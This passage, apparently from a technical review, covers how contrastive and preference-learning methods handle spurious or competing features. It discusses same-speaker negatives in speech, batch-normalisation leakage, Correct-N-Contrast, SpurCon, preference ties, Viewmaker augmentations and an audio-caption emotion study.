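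A longer run with only two clusters per stage shows the change within single encoders. Through stage 4, each new encoder represented the digit and little of the photograph. At stage 5, with the data in at most 32 groups, the new encoder switched to the photograph, and its readout of the digit dropped. Each group still contained more than a thousand images, so the handwritten digits differed enough to tell most anchors from their negatives. The switch therefore suggests that the photograph had become easier to use than those differences.

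Training each new encoder from scratch also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues initialized each one with the previous encoder's weights, the readout of shape on Trifeature reached only 42%, compared with 75% for the standard method at the same temperature. They conclude that features already learned make it harder to learn new ones. If so, methods that change the negatives while training a single encoder have a disadvantage that the staged method avoids.

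The gain was small on ImageNet, which had no artificially added competing feature. A ResNet-34 trained with SimCLR reached 45.6% after the first stage, 47.7% with two encoders and 48.2% with three. Some of this improvement probably comes from the longer vector alone.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the larger of two CLIP image encoders in three further stages on 12 million image-caption pairs, keeping the text encoder fixed. They tested it on MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that CLIP places close together although they differ in a visible detail. Average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 32.6%, but accuracy on orientation and direction fell from 26.7% to 6.7%. That fall amounts to three items, since the scores change in steps of about 6.7 points, which implies about 15 items per attribute. The experiment did not include a run fine-tuned on the same pairs with ordinary negatives, so its results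 cannot separate the effect of the clusters from that of the additional training.

### Negatives from the same speaker

Recorded speech naturally contains a competing feature, the speaker's voice. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord and colleagues trained an encoder to use the audio so far to pick out the true continuation, up to 120 milliseconds ahead, from other fragments. If the other fragments come from different people, the encoder can identify the continuation by voice, without any information about the words.

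One experiment varied the source of the negatives and measured how well a linear classifier could sort phones, the individual sounds of speech, into 41 categories.

| Source of negatives | Phone accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mixed speakers | 64.6% |
| Same speaker | 65.5% |
| Mixed speakers, current recording excluded | 57.3% |
| Same speaker, current recording excluded | 64.6% |
| Current recording only | 65.2% |

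Drawing negatives from the same speaker raised phone accuracy by 7.3 percentage points when the current recording was excluded. The gain was only 0.9 points when it was included, because the mixed negatives then already contained fragments in the anchor's voice. Apparently, only some of the negatives need to have the same voice for the encoder to learn the sounds, which agrees with the calculation that InfoNCE gives collisions most of the weight.

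*An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning* (2019) argues that negatives from the same recording encourage the encoder to learn phonetic content but not the speaker. The table supports the claim about phonetic content. Testing the claim about the speaker would require a speaker readout after training with same-speaker negatives, but Van den Oord and colleagues report one only for the mixed setting, where its accuracy was 97.4% among 251 people.

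Later work has also drawn negatives from the same speaker or utterance. *Unsupervised pretraining transfers well across languages* (2020) samples negatives within each speaker. *Unsupervised Speech Segmentation and Variable Rate Representation Learning* (2021) compares negatives from the same utterance with negatives from mixed utterances for finding phone and word boundaries. Same-utterance negatives raised the R-value, a segmentation score where higher is better, from 86.3 to 86.7 for phones on the TIMIT recordings and from 72.0 to 80.2 on the Buckeye recordings. For words, the score rose by about three points on both.

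In speaker recognition, the model should learn features of the voice and ignore the words. The methods described in *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026) therefore treat every negative as coming from a different speaker. Occasionally a negative comes from the same speaker, but researchers generally consider the effect of these false negatives negligible.

### A shortcut through batch normalisation

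The network can also add a shortcut that none of the original images contains. Batch normalisation, a common layer in image networks, rescales each activation using its mean and spread over a group of images, so every embedding contains some information about the other images in its group. When training runs on several processors, each usually normalises its own group separately.

*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), which introduced MoCo, reports that this layer kept the encoder from learning good representations. It suggests that the layer may leak information between images. If both views of an image pass through the same processor, they share their group's statistics, while MoCo's negatives come from earlier batches with different statistics. The statistics are then constant within positive pairs and vary across negatives, as colour does in a mixed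 batch of drawings.

MoCo shuffles the images among processors before encoding one of the two views and restores their order afterwards. The anchor and its positive are then encoded alongside different images, so their batch statistics no longer match. According to the paper, this solved the problem, which supports the explanation.

*Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) lists other remedies. SimCLR computes the statistics over the images on all processors together, so the positive and the negatives share the same statistics, which can't be used to tell them apart. Other methods normalise each image by itself, or use running averages instead of the current batch's statistics.

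These remedies can perform differently. *EqCo* (2020) trained SiMo, a contrastive method, for 100 epochs and reached 58.8% accuracy with shuffling and 64.4% with shared statistics. It attributes the gap to SiMo's projection network rather than to leakage, but does not test this. MoCo's shuffling failed to prevent the shortcut in *GraphMoco* (2023), which encodes computer programs as graphs. Its network merges all the graphs in a batch into one large graph before encoding them, so GraphMoco shuffles the graphs earlier, while packing the data.

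### Text sources and class balance

Text encoders often train on pairs from many sources, such as forum questions with their answers and article titles with their abstracts. In a mixed batch, the style of a source helps the encoder match a question with its answer. With 30 equally common sources and many negatives, recognising the source could lower InfoNCE by up to log 30, or about 3.4. It doesn't lower the loss if each batch comes from a single source. However, single-source batches can create false negatives, because a forum on one subject may contain several good answers to the same question, and all but one of them are treated as negatives.

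Testing whether such batches work requires training on the same pairs with both kinds of batch, because a high score on a text benchmark also depends on the data and the network. Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues (2024) released the full training data and code for their text encoder in *Nomic Embed*, so outsiders can run this kind of comparison.

How evenly a feature divides the batch also matters. Zhang and colleagues cite *The hidden uniform cluster prior in self-supervised learning* (Assran, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) for the suggestion that a hidden assumption about how data are distributed may cause feature suppression. The collision calculation shows one way this could happen. With many negatives and a low temperature, a yes-or-no feature that splits the batch in half lowers InfoNCE by up to 0.69, while one present in only 5% of images lowers it by about 0.20. An encoder with limited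 capacity would therefore gain more from encoding a background feature that splits the batch evenly than from encoding a rare object. Including more images of that object in the batch would narrow the difference.

### Faster learning or different features

Hard negatives can speed up the learning of features that ordinary training would find anyway, and *FaceNet* recommends its mining rule mainly for fast convergence. A better score after a fixed number of epochs could therefore come from faster learning or from new features. With β = 1, Robinson, Chuang and colleagues matched SimCLR's 400-epoch accuracy after 60 epochs on STL10 and 125 on CIFAR-100. After 400 epochs, their best settings were still 7.3 points ahead on STL10 and 3 points ahead on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, a small gain disappeared as the number of negatives grew. These scores measure only object classification, so they don't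 show whether the encoders had learned different features or the same ones more accurately.

Separate readouts of competing features, taken after long training, are better evidence. Van den Oord and colleagues trained their speech encoders until the encoders stopped improving, so slow learning probably doesn't explain the 7.3-point drop with mixed speakers. For CIFAR-MNIST, Zhang and colleagues compared their three-stage training with a method that varies the temperature during training, and ran each for 600 epochs in total. The readout of the photograph was 9% for the varying-temperature method and 87% for the staged encoders.

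## Experiments that pair examples by a known or guessed attribute

When a dataset has class labels and researchers know or can guess each example's spurious attribute, they can choose pairs on which the shortcut fails. They take positives with the anchor's class but a different value of the attribute, and negatives with the same value but a different class. This lets them control both class and attribute, whereas hard negatives chosen without labels only tend to share the anchor's dominant feature, and some belong to its class.

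### One batch of birds

Waterbirds, a standard test of spurious correlation, consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

Suppose the anchor is a waterbird on water, with four positives and four negatives. If class alone determines the pairs, the positives are mostly waterbirds on water and the negatives are mostly landbirds on land. Under the rule above, the positives are four waterbirds on land and the negatives are four landbirds on water. The table gives the mean InfoNCE loss at τ = 0.1, scoring one positive at a time, for encoders that give each class or background its own orthogonal vector.

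| What the encoder represents | Pairs chosen by class | Pairs chosen by class and background |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Background | 0.29 | 11.4 |
| Class and background equally | 0.009 | 1.61 |
| Class | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

Choosing pairs by class lets an encoder remove most of the loss by representing only the background. Under the rule, negatives share the anchor's background and positives don't, so such an encoder gives every negative the same embedding as the anchor and every positive an embedding orthogonal to it. With these pairs, even an encoder that represents both the background and the class does no better than one that represents nothing.

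The earlier table of invariants omitted this case, in which the attribute differs within positive pairs but is the same for an anchor and its negatives. A batch of only red drawings removes the incentive to encode colour, whereas these pairs penalise an encoder for doing so. The rule can't work if a combination of class and attribute is missing from the data. Without any waterbirds on land, for example, a waterbird on water would have no positives.

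### Correct-N-Contrast

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, apply the rule without attribute labels for the training data. They rely on the shortcut itself to supply the guesses. A network trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds tends to go by the background, so an image it classifies as a waterbird probably shows water. The method has two stages:

1. Train a first model to predict the class, with early stopping or strong weight decay so that it doesn't memorise the labels. Save its prediction for every training image. Alternatively, sort the outputs of its last hidden layer into as many clusters as there are classes, which worked better.
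2. Train a second model from the start. For each anchor, draw positives with the same class but a different first-stage prediction, and negatives with a different class but the same prediction. Update the model on a weighted sum of the supervised contrastive loss and an ordinary classification loss.

The contrastive loss acts on the encoder's output, without a projection network, because the aim is to remove the attribute from the vectors that the classifier uses.

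The tests used four datasets. In a set of coloured digits, 99.5% of training images have the colour associated with their class, while test colours are random. In CelebA, the class is blond or not blond and the attribute is gender, and only 6% of the blond people are men. In CivilComments, the class is whether a comment is toxic and the attribute is whether it mentions one of eight demographic identities. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Just Train Twice also trains a first model, but gives more weight to the examples it got wrong. Group DRO uses the true group of every training example and minimises the loss on the worst group.

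| Training method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.5% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 69.3% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 77.4% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 78.5% | 89.9% | 88.9% | 69.8% |

Correct-N-Contrast comes close to Group DRO on all four datasets, though on CivilComments it does no better than Just Train Twice. Its average accuracy is lower than that of ordinary training on Waterbirds (90.9% against 97.3%), CelebA (89.9% against 94.9%) and CivilComments (81.7% against 92.1%). Some loss is expected, since the shortcut gives the right answer for most examples. On the digits, ordinary training averages 20.1%, about what a classifier that uses only colour would score if each digit's colour were chosen at random from five.

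### Which part of the rule matters

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues also relaxed the rule one part at a time. When they chose both positives and negatives by class alone, as Khosla and colleagues do, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was almost the same as with ordinary training.

| Positives | Negatives | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | Different class | 62.3% | 61.5% |
| Same class, different prediction | Different class | 82.2% | 79.2% |
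| Same class, different prediction | Same prediction | 86.1% | 75.0% |
| Same class, different prediction | Different class, same prediction | 88.5% | 88.8% |

The positives account for most of the gain. Compared with pairs chosen by class, the full rule reduced the estimated information that the embeddings held about the attribute from 4.84 to 0.02 on Waterbirds, but only from 3.22 to 1.45 on CelebA. The CelebA classifier reached 88.8% accuracy on its worst group even though its embeddings still contained a good deal of information about gender.

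The paper gives a theoretical reason to bring examples of one class together across attribute values. For a class with groups 𝒢, its theorem bounds the gap between worst-group and average loss, with probability 1 − δ, by

$$B\,C_1\,A + C_2\,\max_{g\in\mathcal G}\sqrt{\frac{8\log(|\mathcal{G}|/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

Here A is the largest average distance between the embeddings of two groups, B limits the size of the classifier's weights, C₁ limits how fast the loss can change, C₂ is the largest possible loss and n_g is the number of training examples in group g. The second term is large for rare groups, which are the ones that cause concern. With two groups and δ = 0.05, it is 0.17 C₂ for a group of 1,000 but 0.77 C₂ for a group of 50. Since the gap can never exceed C₂, the bound guarantees little about a rare group, though it does give a reason to reduce A.

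### How good the guesses must be

The first model guessed the attribute correctly for 94.7% of Waterbirds images and 84.0% of CelebA images. Replacing its guesses with true labels raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.6 and 0.4 points. Random errors lowered accuracy far more on the coloured digits, from 80.6% with true labels to 76.5% when each label had a 1% chance of random replacement, 61.3% at 10% and 53.2% at 25%. Just Train Twice fell further, from 78.4% to 43.6%.

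The digits are so sensitive to labelling errors because only 0.5% of them have an unusual colour. If about 8% of the labels are wrong, only around one in seventeen of the images labelled as having an unusual colour really do. Most of the positives chosen to differ in colour from the anchor then have the same colour, and training on these pairs again rewards the shortcut. The tolerable error rate is therefore lower when the exceptions are rarer.

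### Negatives from the anchor's cluster

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, start from a network that has learned the shortcut and look for a subnetwork that doesn't use it. They sort the network's embeddings into eight clusters and select about 10% of the training images, balanced by class and with extra images from clusters where their class is rare. They then freeze the weights and learn which ones to keep, usually about half, using a contrastive loss, a classification loss and a penalty on the number of weights kept. Finally, they briefly fine-tune this subnetwork on the same images.

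Their positives have the anchor's class but come from another cluster. Their negatives come from the anchor's own cluster and can have any class, whereas Correct-N-Contrast requires negatives from a different class than the anchor's. For a waterbird on water, the negatives can include other waterbirds on water. On CelebA, about 97% of the images in a cluster belonged to its main class. The images selected for training are more mixed in class than that, but many negatives will still share the anchor's class. The contrastive loss therefore mainly breaks up the clusters, and the classification loss has to keep the classes apart.

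In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le and colleagues found that requiring negatives to come from a different class lowered worst-group accuracy, probably because their clusters are so pure that they contain too few suitable negatives. In Correct-N-Contrast, dropping that requirement lowered accuracy on CelebA by 13.8 points. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the methods differ. Correct-N-Contrast stops training its first model before it fully fits the classes and then trains a new network, while *Out of Spuriousity* clusters the representations of a fully trained network and uses the loss only to select weights.

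The method raised worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 89.7% on CelebA and from 74.9% to 82.5% on Waterbirds. Accuracy on the worst group also rose from 34.4% to 75.1% on skin photographs from the ISIC collection, where coloured patches appear only beside harmless lesions. The researchers had to add patches to images of cancer to create the missing test group.

Selecting balanced images accounts for part of these gains. In a separate CelebA comparison with a smaller network, fine-tuning on the selected images alone gave 78.9%, while the full method gave 89.6%. Removing the contrastive loss from the full method lowered the result to 41.8%. Using true gender labels instead of the clusters gave 84.8%, so the clusters may also capture other attributes that matter.

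### Attributes named by an expert

In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) ask an expert to name the attribute. In chest X-rays, the task is to detect pneumothorax (air around the lung), and the attribute is a medical device such as the tube used to treat it. In skin photographs, the task is to detect cancer, and the attribute is a ruler in the picture.

The expert picks ten images for each combination of class and attribute, or 40 in all. A pretrained encoder embeds these images, and the method averages the embeddings for each value of the attribute. It then assigns every other image the value whose average is most similar to that image's embedding. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the method ranks a random image with the attribute above one without it. The AUC was 97.3% for medical devices and 95.4% for Waterbirds backgrounds, but only 80.9% for rulers.

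Nadir and colleagues then train a small projection network on the frozen encoder. They use all images of other classes as negatives, so they apply the rule only to positives. A positive pair gets a weight of 4 if the images share a patient and class but differ in the attribute, 2 if they share all three, and 1 if they share only the class. X-rays of one patient with and without a tube may differ in little else. For Waterbirds, the bird's species takes the place of the patient. On simple generated images, worst-group accuracy was 60.3% with equal weights and 78.5% when only the first kind of pair got extra weight.

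| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the frozen embeddings | 58.1% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Same, giving rare groups more weight | 79.4% | 71.0% | 58.6% |
| SpurCon | 87.1% | 73.0% | 65.0% |

The method in the second row uses the inferred attribute without contrastive training and achieves most of the improvement. On the X-rays, it gains 35.4 points, and contrastive training adds 2 more. When 20% of the inferred labels for the skin photographs were wrong, SpurCon fell to 54.7%, below the reweighted classifier with its original labels.

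Worst-group accuracy can be poor simply because a class is rare, so the zero in the last column doesn't show that the plain classifier used rulers. Only 115 of the 6,345 test images show cancer, so a classifier that calls every lesion harmless scores 98.2% on average and 0% on cancer, with or without a ruler. The plain classifier had exactly these scores, and its AUC for cancer was slightly higher than SpurCon's (86.3% against 84.8%).

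Worst-group accuracy can also be noisy. Only 27 test images show cancer with a ruler, so a single image changes that group's accuracy by 3.7 points. The worst group can differ between methods too. The reweighted classifier scored 58.6% on its worst group, which doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 27, or out of the 88 images of cancer without a ruler, so that group must have been one of the groups of harmless lesions.

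### A setting for the strength of invariance

Sometimes researchers know only where each example came from. Makino, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Contrastive Block Disentanglement*, use such environment labels, for instance the hospital that prepared a tissue sample. They train two encoders, one that groups images by class and another that groups them by environment. A further loss acts on the first encoder. If P_j is the softmax probability of matching the anchor with example j, based on their similarity, this loss is

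$$L_{\text{inv}} = \left|\sum_{j\in\text{same environment}}\log P_j - \sum_{j\in\text{other environments}}\log P_j\right|$$

The weight α sets how strongly training discourages the encoder from grouping images by environment. The formula compares sums rather than averages, so evenly mixed embeddings minimise it only when about half of the other images in the batch share the anchor's environment. It therefore suits data with two equally common environments better than data with many.

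In one experiment, the training digits were coloured in shades of red in one environment and green in the other, with the shade revealing the digit. The test digits were white. Another experiment used the Camelyon17 tissue images, where the model must detect tumours in samples from a hospital absent from training.

| Accuracy in a new environment | Coloured digits | Tumour detection |
|---|---|---|
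| Ordinary training | 37.8% | 65.8% |
| α = 0 | 25.5% | 61.9% |
| α = 192 | 82.9% | 72.7% |

As α rose, accuracy improved in the new environment and declined on held-out data from the training environments. Makino and colleagues tuned the competing methods on data from the training environments, but note that tuning α the same way would set it to zero. The comparison at 192 therefore shows what that setting can achieve, not what a user without data from the new environment would obtain. On two other image collections, PACS and VLCS, accuracy in the training and new environments rose and fell together, and changing α produced no such trade-off.

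### Preference pairs labelled as ties

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related method for preference training, in which a language model learns which of two responses people prefer, rather than an encoder learning to produce useful embeddings. The method adds ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in features that shouldn't matter, and randomly labels one response in each pair as the winner.

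Let m be the difference between the rewards that the model implicitly assigns to the two responses. Averaged over both labels, and with σ the logistic function, the loss on a tie is

$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac12\left[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\right]$$

The loss on a tied pair is lowest at m = 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at m = 2 or −2. Training therefore pushes the model to give both examples the same reward. Only irrelevant features differ within a tied pair, so if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the weights on the irrelevant ones have to shrink.

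*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* identifies two ways ordinary preference pairs lead a model to give weight to spurious features. Preferred responses may have more of the feature on average, or the feature may be correlated with one that does matter. Adding more data from the same source does not remove either cause.

In one experiment, the language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned to choose the better of two hotels. Quality depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities, but in the training data it was also almost perfectly correlated with irrelevant details such as the street number. When the test reversed that correlation, accuracy was 64% after ordinary training. Adding 30% of ties, which are pairs of equally good hotels, raised it to 87% when the tied hotels differed strongly in the irrelevant details and to 77% when they differed little. Accuracy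 on data like the training set stayed at 91–92%. Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so the 10-point difference in accuracy supports the proposed mechanism, though only for synthetic data and a small model.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* that ties differ in their effect. In their linear model, a tie with m = 0 has no effect, and some ties increase reliance on irrelevant features once the other weights readjust. Choosing the best ties requires knowing those features. A simpler method is to pick the ties with the largest absolute m, which they report reduces this reliance about as much as random selection does while using fewer ties. They made their candidate ties with a known transformation that changes the irrelevant features and roughly preserves the rest.

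A tie between two responses resembles a positive pair of images showing waterbirds on different backgrounds, because both teach the model to disregard a difference. But a tie only constrains the model's preference between the responses, so the model could satisfy it and still fully represent the irrelevant feature.

### Who identifies the attribute?

The features a first model relies on may be easy to learn without being spurious. Suppose the model recognises waterbirds by their webbed feet and misclassifies those whose feet are under water. Correct-N-Contrast would then pair waterbirds with visible feet and waterbirds with hidden feet as positives, and the second model would learn to ignore a real sign of the class. Someone still has to judge whether the first model's rule is a shortcut.

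The first model's mistakes also disappear if it trains for too long. Le and colleagues report that their ordinary model reached about 99% training accuracy, which left too few mistakes for methods that depend on them.

"Without group labels" often means without them in the training set only. According to Le and colleagues, Correct-N-Contrast and several other methods still use attribute labels in the validation set to choose their settings. The Waterbirds validation set is particularly helpful because each class appears equally often on land and on water. Building it required knowing that the background is spurious. Retraining only the last layer of a network on a class-balanced sample from the training set gave 75.5% worst-group accuracy. Le and colleagues cite 92.6% for the same approach with a sample from the validation set.

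Evaluation has the same limitation, since worst-group accuracy covers only the attributes that someone has named. Le and colleagues tested their CelebA model on six attributes. Worst-group accuracy rose from 48.5% to 88.9% for groups defined by gender and from 42.3% to 89.6% for groups defined by having no beard. For groups defined by youth, it fell from 88.2% to 82.0%, a decline that a test on gender alone would have missed. The paper nevertheless describes an improvement for all six attributes.

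## Experiments that change the positive pairs and the dataset

Without class labels, researchers control what the two members of a positive pair share mainly by choosing the augmentations. When the pairs are sound clips and captions, the dataset determines what they share, because only what a caption states or implies about its clip can help match the two.

### Colour in two crops of one photograph

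Two random crops of a photograph have similar colours partly because lighting and camera settings affect every pixel, and partly because the same sand, grass or sky often appears in both. Google Research's *Advancing Self-Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning with SimCLR* describes a match between colour histograms, which count how often each colour occurs, as a trivial kind of agreement that the augmentations have to prevent. SimCLR (2020) prevents it by combining random crops with random colour distortion.

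A simple model shows how much distortion this takes. Suppose a colour measurement, such as average redness, varies between photographs with variance 1, and augmentation adds independent noise with variance σ² to each view. If everything is normally distributed, the two views share

$$I = -\tfrac12 \log_2\left(1 - \frac{1}{(1+\sigma^2)^2}\right)$$

bits of information about the measurement. If cropping alone gives σ² = 0.01, they share 2.8 bits. Five independent measurements would then supply 14 bits, enough to pick one photograph out of about 16,000. If colour distortion raises σ² to 1, the five measurements together supply only about one bit, and the encoder needs other features to match the views.

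Random distortion weakens colour as a cue without removing it. Tamkin and colleagues point out that converting every image to greyscale would make an encoder ignore colour completely. Researchers generally don't do this, because colour is useful for many later tasks, such as identifying bird species.

Removing even some of the colour information can make representations less useful. *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Auroral Identification and Classification* (2021) applied SimCLR to images of auroras and found that colour distortion improved classification somewhat but made the representations worse for clustering and other tasks, so the final system left it out.

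### What two views should share

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, propose a rule for choosing views when the later task is known. They measure what two views share by their mutual information I(v₁; v₂), the amount that one view reveals about the other. For an image x with label y, the best views solve

$$\min\, I(v_1; v_2) \quad\text{subject to}\quad I(v_1; y) = I(v_2; y) = I(x; y)$$

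Each view in a positive pair should contain as much information about the label as the original image does, and the two views should share no other information. The encoder learns irrelevant details when the views share too much and misses information the task needs when they share too little, so accuracy should rise and then fall as the shared information decreases.

Tian and colleagues used pairs of 64-pixel patches from high-resolution photographs as positive pairs and varied the distance between the patches from 64 to 384 pixels. Linear readout on two sets of object images was best at a distance of 128 pixels. On ImageNet, intermediate strengths of colour distortion and cropping also gave the best results.

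Their rule assumes that the encoder keeps all the information the views share, but another of their experiments shows that this can fail. They made videos of a handwritten digit moving across a fixed photograph. The first view was a sequence of frames, and the second was a later image that shared only chosen features with it. The table gives the errors of a linear readout.

| What the views share | Digit class | Background class | Digit position |
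|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 4.0 pixels |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 pixels |
| Digit and background | 88.2% | 53.9% | 16.3 pixels |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 pixels |
| Training with labels instead | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.9 pixels |

Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90%. When the views share the background, the encoder learns almost nothing about the digit, even if they share the digit too. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background carries most of the shared information and serves as a shortcut. To teach the encoder the digit, the views must therefore share the digit and have different backgrounds. No fixed choice of shared features in the table produces an encoder that captures both the digit and the background.

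They also trained a network to recode an image's colours and split the result into two views that are as hard as possible to match. Without labels, the network often removed too much information, and the results varied between runs. Adding a loss that used labels to keep the object class recognisable in both views raised readout accuracy on STL-10 from 82.4% to 86.0%. The ordinary red, green and blue channels gave 81.5%. When the image was already split into brightness and colour, the same method gained only 0.4 points over using those channels unchanged.

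### Views that sometimes destroy the label

Tamkin and colleagues argue that the rule that augmentations should preserve labels suits a single task, but a general-purpose encoder has to serve many. They also doubt that augmentation is meant to make encoders fully invariant. Repeated brightness shifts eventually turn any photograph black or white, so an encoder fully invariant to them would have to give all photographs the same embedding.

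One set of experiments laid shapes, digits or letters over CIFAR-10 photographs and mixed spoken digits with background noise. SimCLR was then trained with the added feature removed from some of the views. Removing it at a higher rate improved the readout of the other feature, and at some rates the encoder learned both well. The accompanying theory of the linear case predicts such an improvement, because noise on one feature speeds up the learning of others.

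How often both views keep the added digit also helps explain this result. Suppose each view loses the digit independently with probability 0.3. Both views then show it in 49% of pairs, which is often enough that recognising it lowers the loss. In the other 51%, the digit cannot be used to match the views. With 510 negatives, as in these experiments, an encoder that uses only the digit has a loss of about 5 or more on those pairs, so using the photograph can still lower the loss substantially.

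Tamkin and colleagues then tested Viewmaker, a network that learns which augmentations to apply. It adds distortion to each view and is trained to raise the contrastive loss, while the encoder is trained to lower it. Unlike the view generator of Tian and colleagues, Viewmaker has a fixed limit on the total distortion. The table compares it with standard augmentations by linear readout. For audio, the standard column uses the better of two augmentation sets.

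| Training data | Feature | Standard | Viewmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with shapes | Photograph | 76.0% | 79.8% |
| | Shape | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Photographs with digits | Photograph | 58.8% | 69.3% |
| | Digit | 86.7% | 94.3% |
| Photographs with letters | Photograph | 74.8% | 71.9% |
| | Letter | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| Speech with background noise | Spoken digit | 64.6% | 71.3% |
| | Noise | 99.9% | 100.0% |

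Viewmaker outperformed the standard augmentations when features competed, except on the photographs with letters. It did worse than them on photographs without added features, scoring 84.5% compared with 86.2%, and on speech without noise, scoring 92.4% compared with 97.0%.

To test whether Viewmaker destroyed the added features, the researchers augmented single images 1,200 times and classified each result. The predicted probability of the correct digit, shape or letter was usually either high or low with Viewmaker, but not with standard augmentations. Viewmaker therefore seems to have left the feature intact in some views and obscured it in others.

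They also prevented Viewmaker from distorting the area around the added feature. Readout of the photograph then fell from 79.8% to 26.0% with shapes, from 69.3% to 50.7% with digits and from 71.9% to 23.2% with letters. This is the strongest evidence that distorting the added feature helps. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because the restriction also forces all the distortion onto the rest of the photograph. The encoder then receives an undistorted added feature and a heavily distorted photograph, which may be why the results with shapes and letters are far worse than with standard augmentations.

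On CelebA, a dataset of photographs labeled for 40 facial attributes, Viewmaker reached an average F1 score of 0.509, compared with 0.334 for standard augmentations. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found.) More than two thirds of the attributes showed the same split between intact and obscured views. This extends the result to natural features, but the experiment lacked the control that protects a feature from distortion.

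Encoders often rely on one feature that two views share and neglect the rest, so hiding that feature some of the time can add more information to the representation than it removes. Tian and colleagues disagree because they assume that the encoder keeps everything the views share, in which case destroying a useful feature could only lose information.

### Spoken words and emotion

Abdul Basit Tonmoy's preprint *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (August 2026) examines the same competition in a large audio dataset. Its encoder belongs to a family described in *Fusion Embedding* (2026). A frozen audio network feeds a frozen model that embeds text and images. Training adjusts only a small connector between them and small adapters in the second model's 28 layers. The adapters operate only on audio, so caption embeddings stay fixed and the encoder has to learn to place each clip near its caption's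 embedding.

Tonmoy added about 150,000 clips of single spoken words, 70,000 clips of read speech and a set of audiobook recordings, which brought the training set to 888,800 clips. Tonmoy then tested recognition of 35 spoken keywords and of emotion in RAVDESS, a collection of acted speech. Both tests are zero-shot, meaning that no classifier is trained and the predicted class is the one whose name has the embedding closest to the clip's.

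| Training | Keyword accuracy | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added speech | 0.133 | 0.348 |
| After the added speech | 0.894 | 0.211 |
| Then 7,442 CREMA-D clips, 150 steps | 0.845 | 0.508 |
| Then 7,442 CREMA-D clips, 400 steps | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| Then 29,428 mined clips, shorter run | 0.923 | 0.216 |
| Then 29,428 mined clips, longer run | 0.929 | 0.210 |

The CREMA-D and mined runs are alternatives that both start from the model in the second row.

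The added speech improved keyword recognition but made emotion recognition worse. A likely reason is that the caption of a spoken-word clip contains only the word. An angry "yes" and a cheerful "yes" have the same caption, so the loss pushes the encoder to map them to the same point. This would be closer to class collapse than to feature suppression.

In CREMA-D, 91 actors speak twelve sentences in six emotions. Training on these clips for 150 steps brought emotion accuracy back up to 0.508, well above its original level, and lowered keyword accuracy by about five points. The model therefore had enough capacity to represent emotion.

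Two random clips usually contain different sentences, although Tonmoy describes the wording of these clips as constant. But there are only twelve sentences. If all are equally common, about eleven of an anchor's 127 negatives in a batch of 128 have the same sentence as the anchor. Much of the loss would therefore remain after the model learned to recognise the sentence, and the model could reduce it by recognising emotion.

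The mined clips came from data the model had already trained on. Tonmoy selected 29,428 clips whose captions named a vocal emotion or a sound such as laughter, with 25,392 different captions among them. The longer run went through these clips 2.6 times, as many times as the 150-step run went through CREMA-D. Emotion accuracy changed by −0.0007, although the captions named emotions. Tonmoy suggests that other details were enough to match a clip with its caption. If a caption mentions a man yelling and ducks nearby, the encoder can match the clip using only the sound of the ducks.

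Two other explanations have little support. The tests use the first 1,024 of the embedding's 2,048 numbers, but using all of them closed only 18% of the gap in emotion accuracy between the models before and after the added speech. Training on the mined clips did not damage the encoder generally either, since accuracy fell by no more than 0.009 on any of nine tasks.

Tonmoy acknowledges that some of the improvement from training on CREMA-D instead of the mined clips could come from CREMA-D's similarity to the test data, RAVDESS. Both datasets contain acted emotions and a few fixed sentences. Each result also comes from a single training run.

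### Similar captions and identical captions

Two further experiments use the same mined clips throughout to avoid the difference in audio. They rely on two measurements of a dataset's captions that can be made without training an encoder.

The collision rate is the share of examples whose exact caption also belongs to another example in a random set of 128. To calculate it, draw many such sets, count the captions in each that occur more than once, including every copy, and divide by the number of captions drawn. If four captions are "angry speech", "angry speech", "sad speech" and "ducks on a lake", two of the four have a duplicate and the rate is 0.5. For a dataset where caption c has frequency p_c, the expected rate in sets of n is approximately

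$$C = \sum_c p_c\left[1 - (1-p_c)^{n-1}\right]$$

CREMA-D has 374 different captions. If they were equally common, C would be 0.29 for sets of 128. The measured value is 0.556, so some captions must be much more common than others.

The mean maximum similarity uses caption embeddings instead of exact matches. It is the average, over all captions in a set, of each caption's highest cosine similarity to any other caption in the set. "Angry speech" and "sad speech" would raise this average without being a collision.

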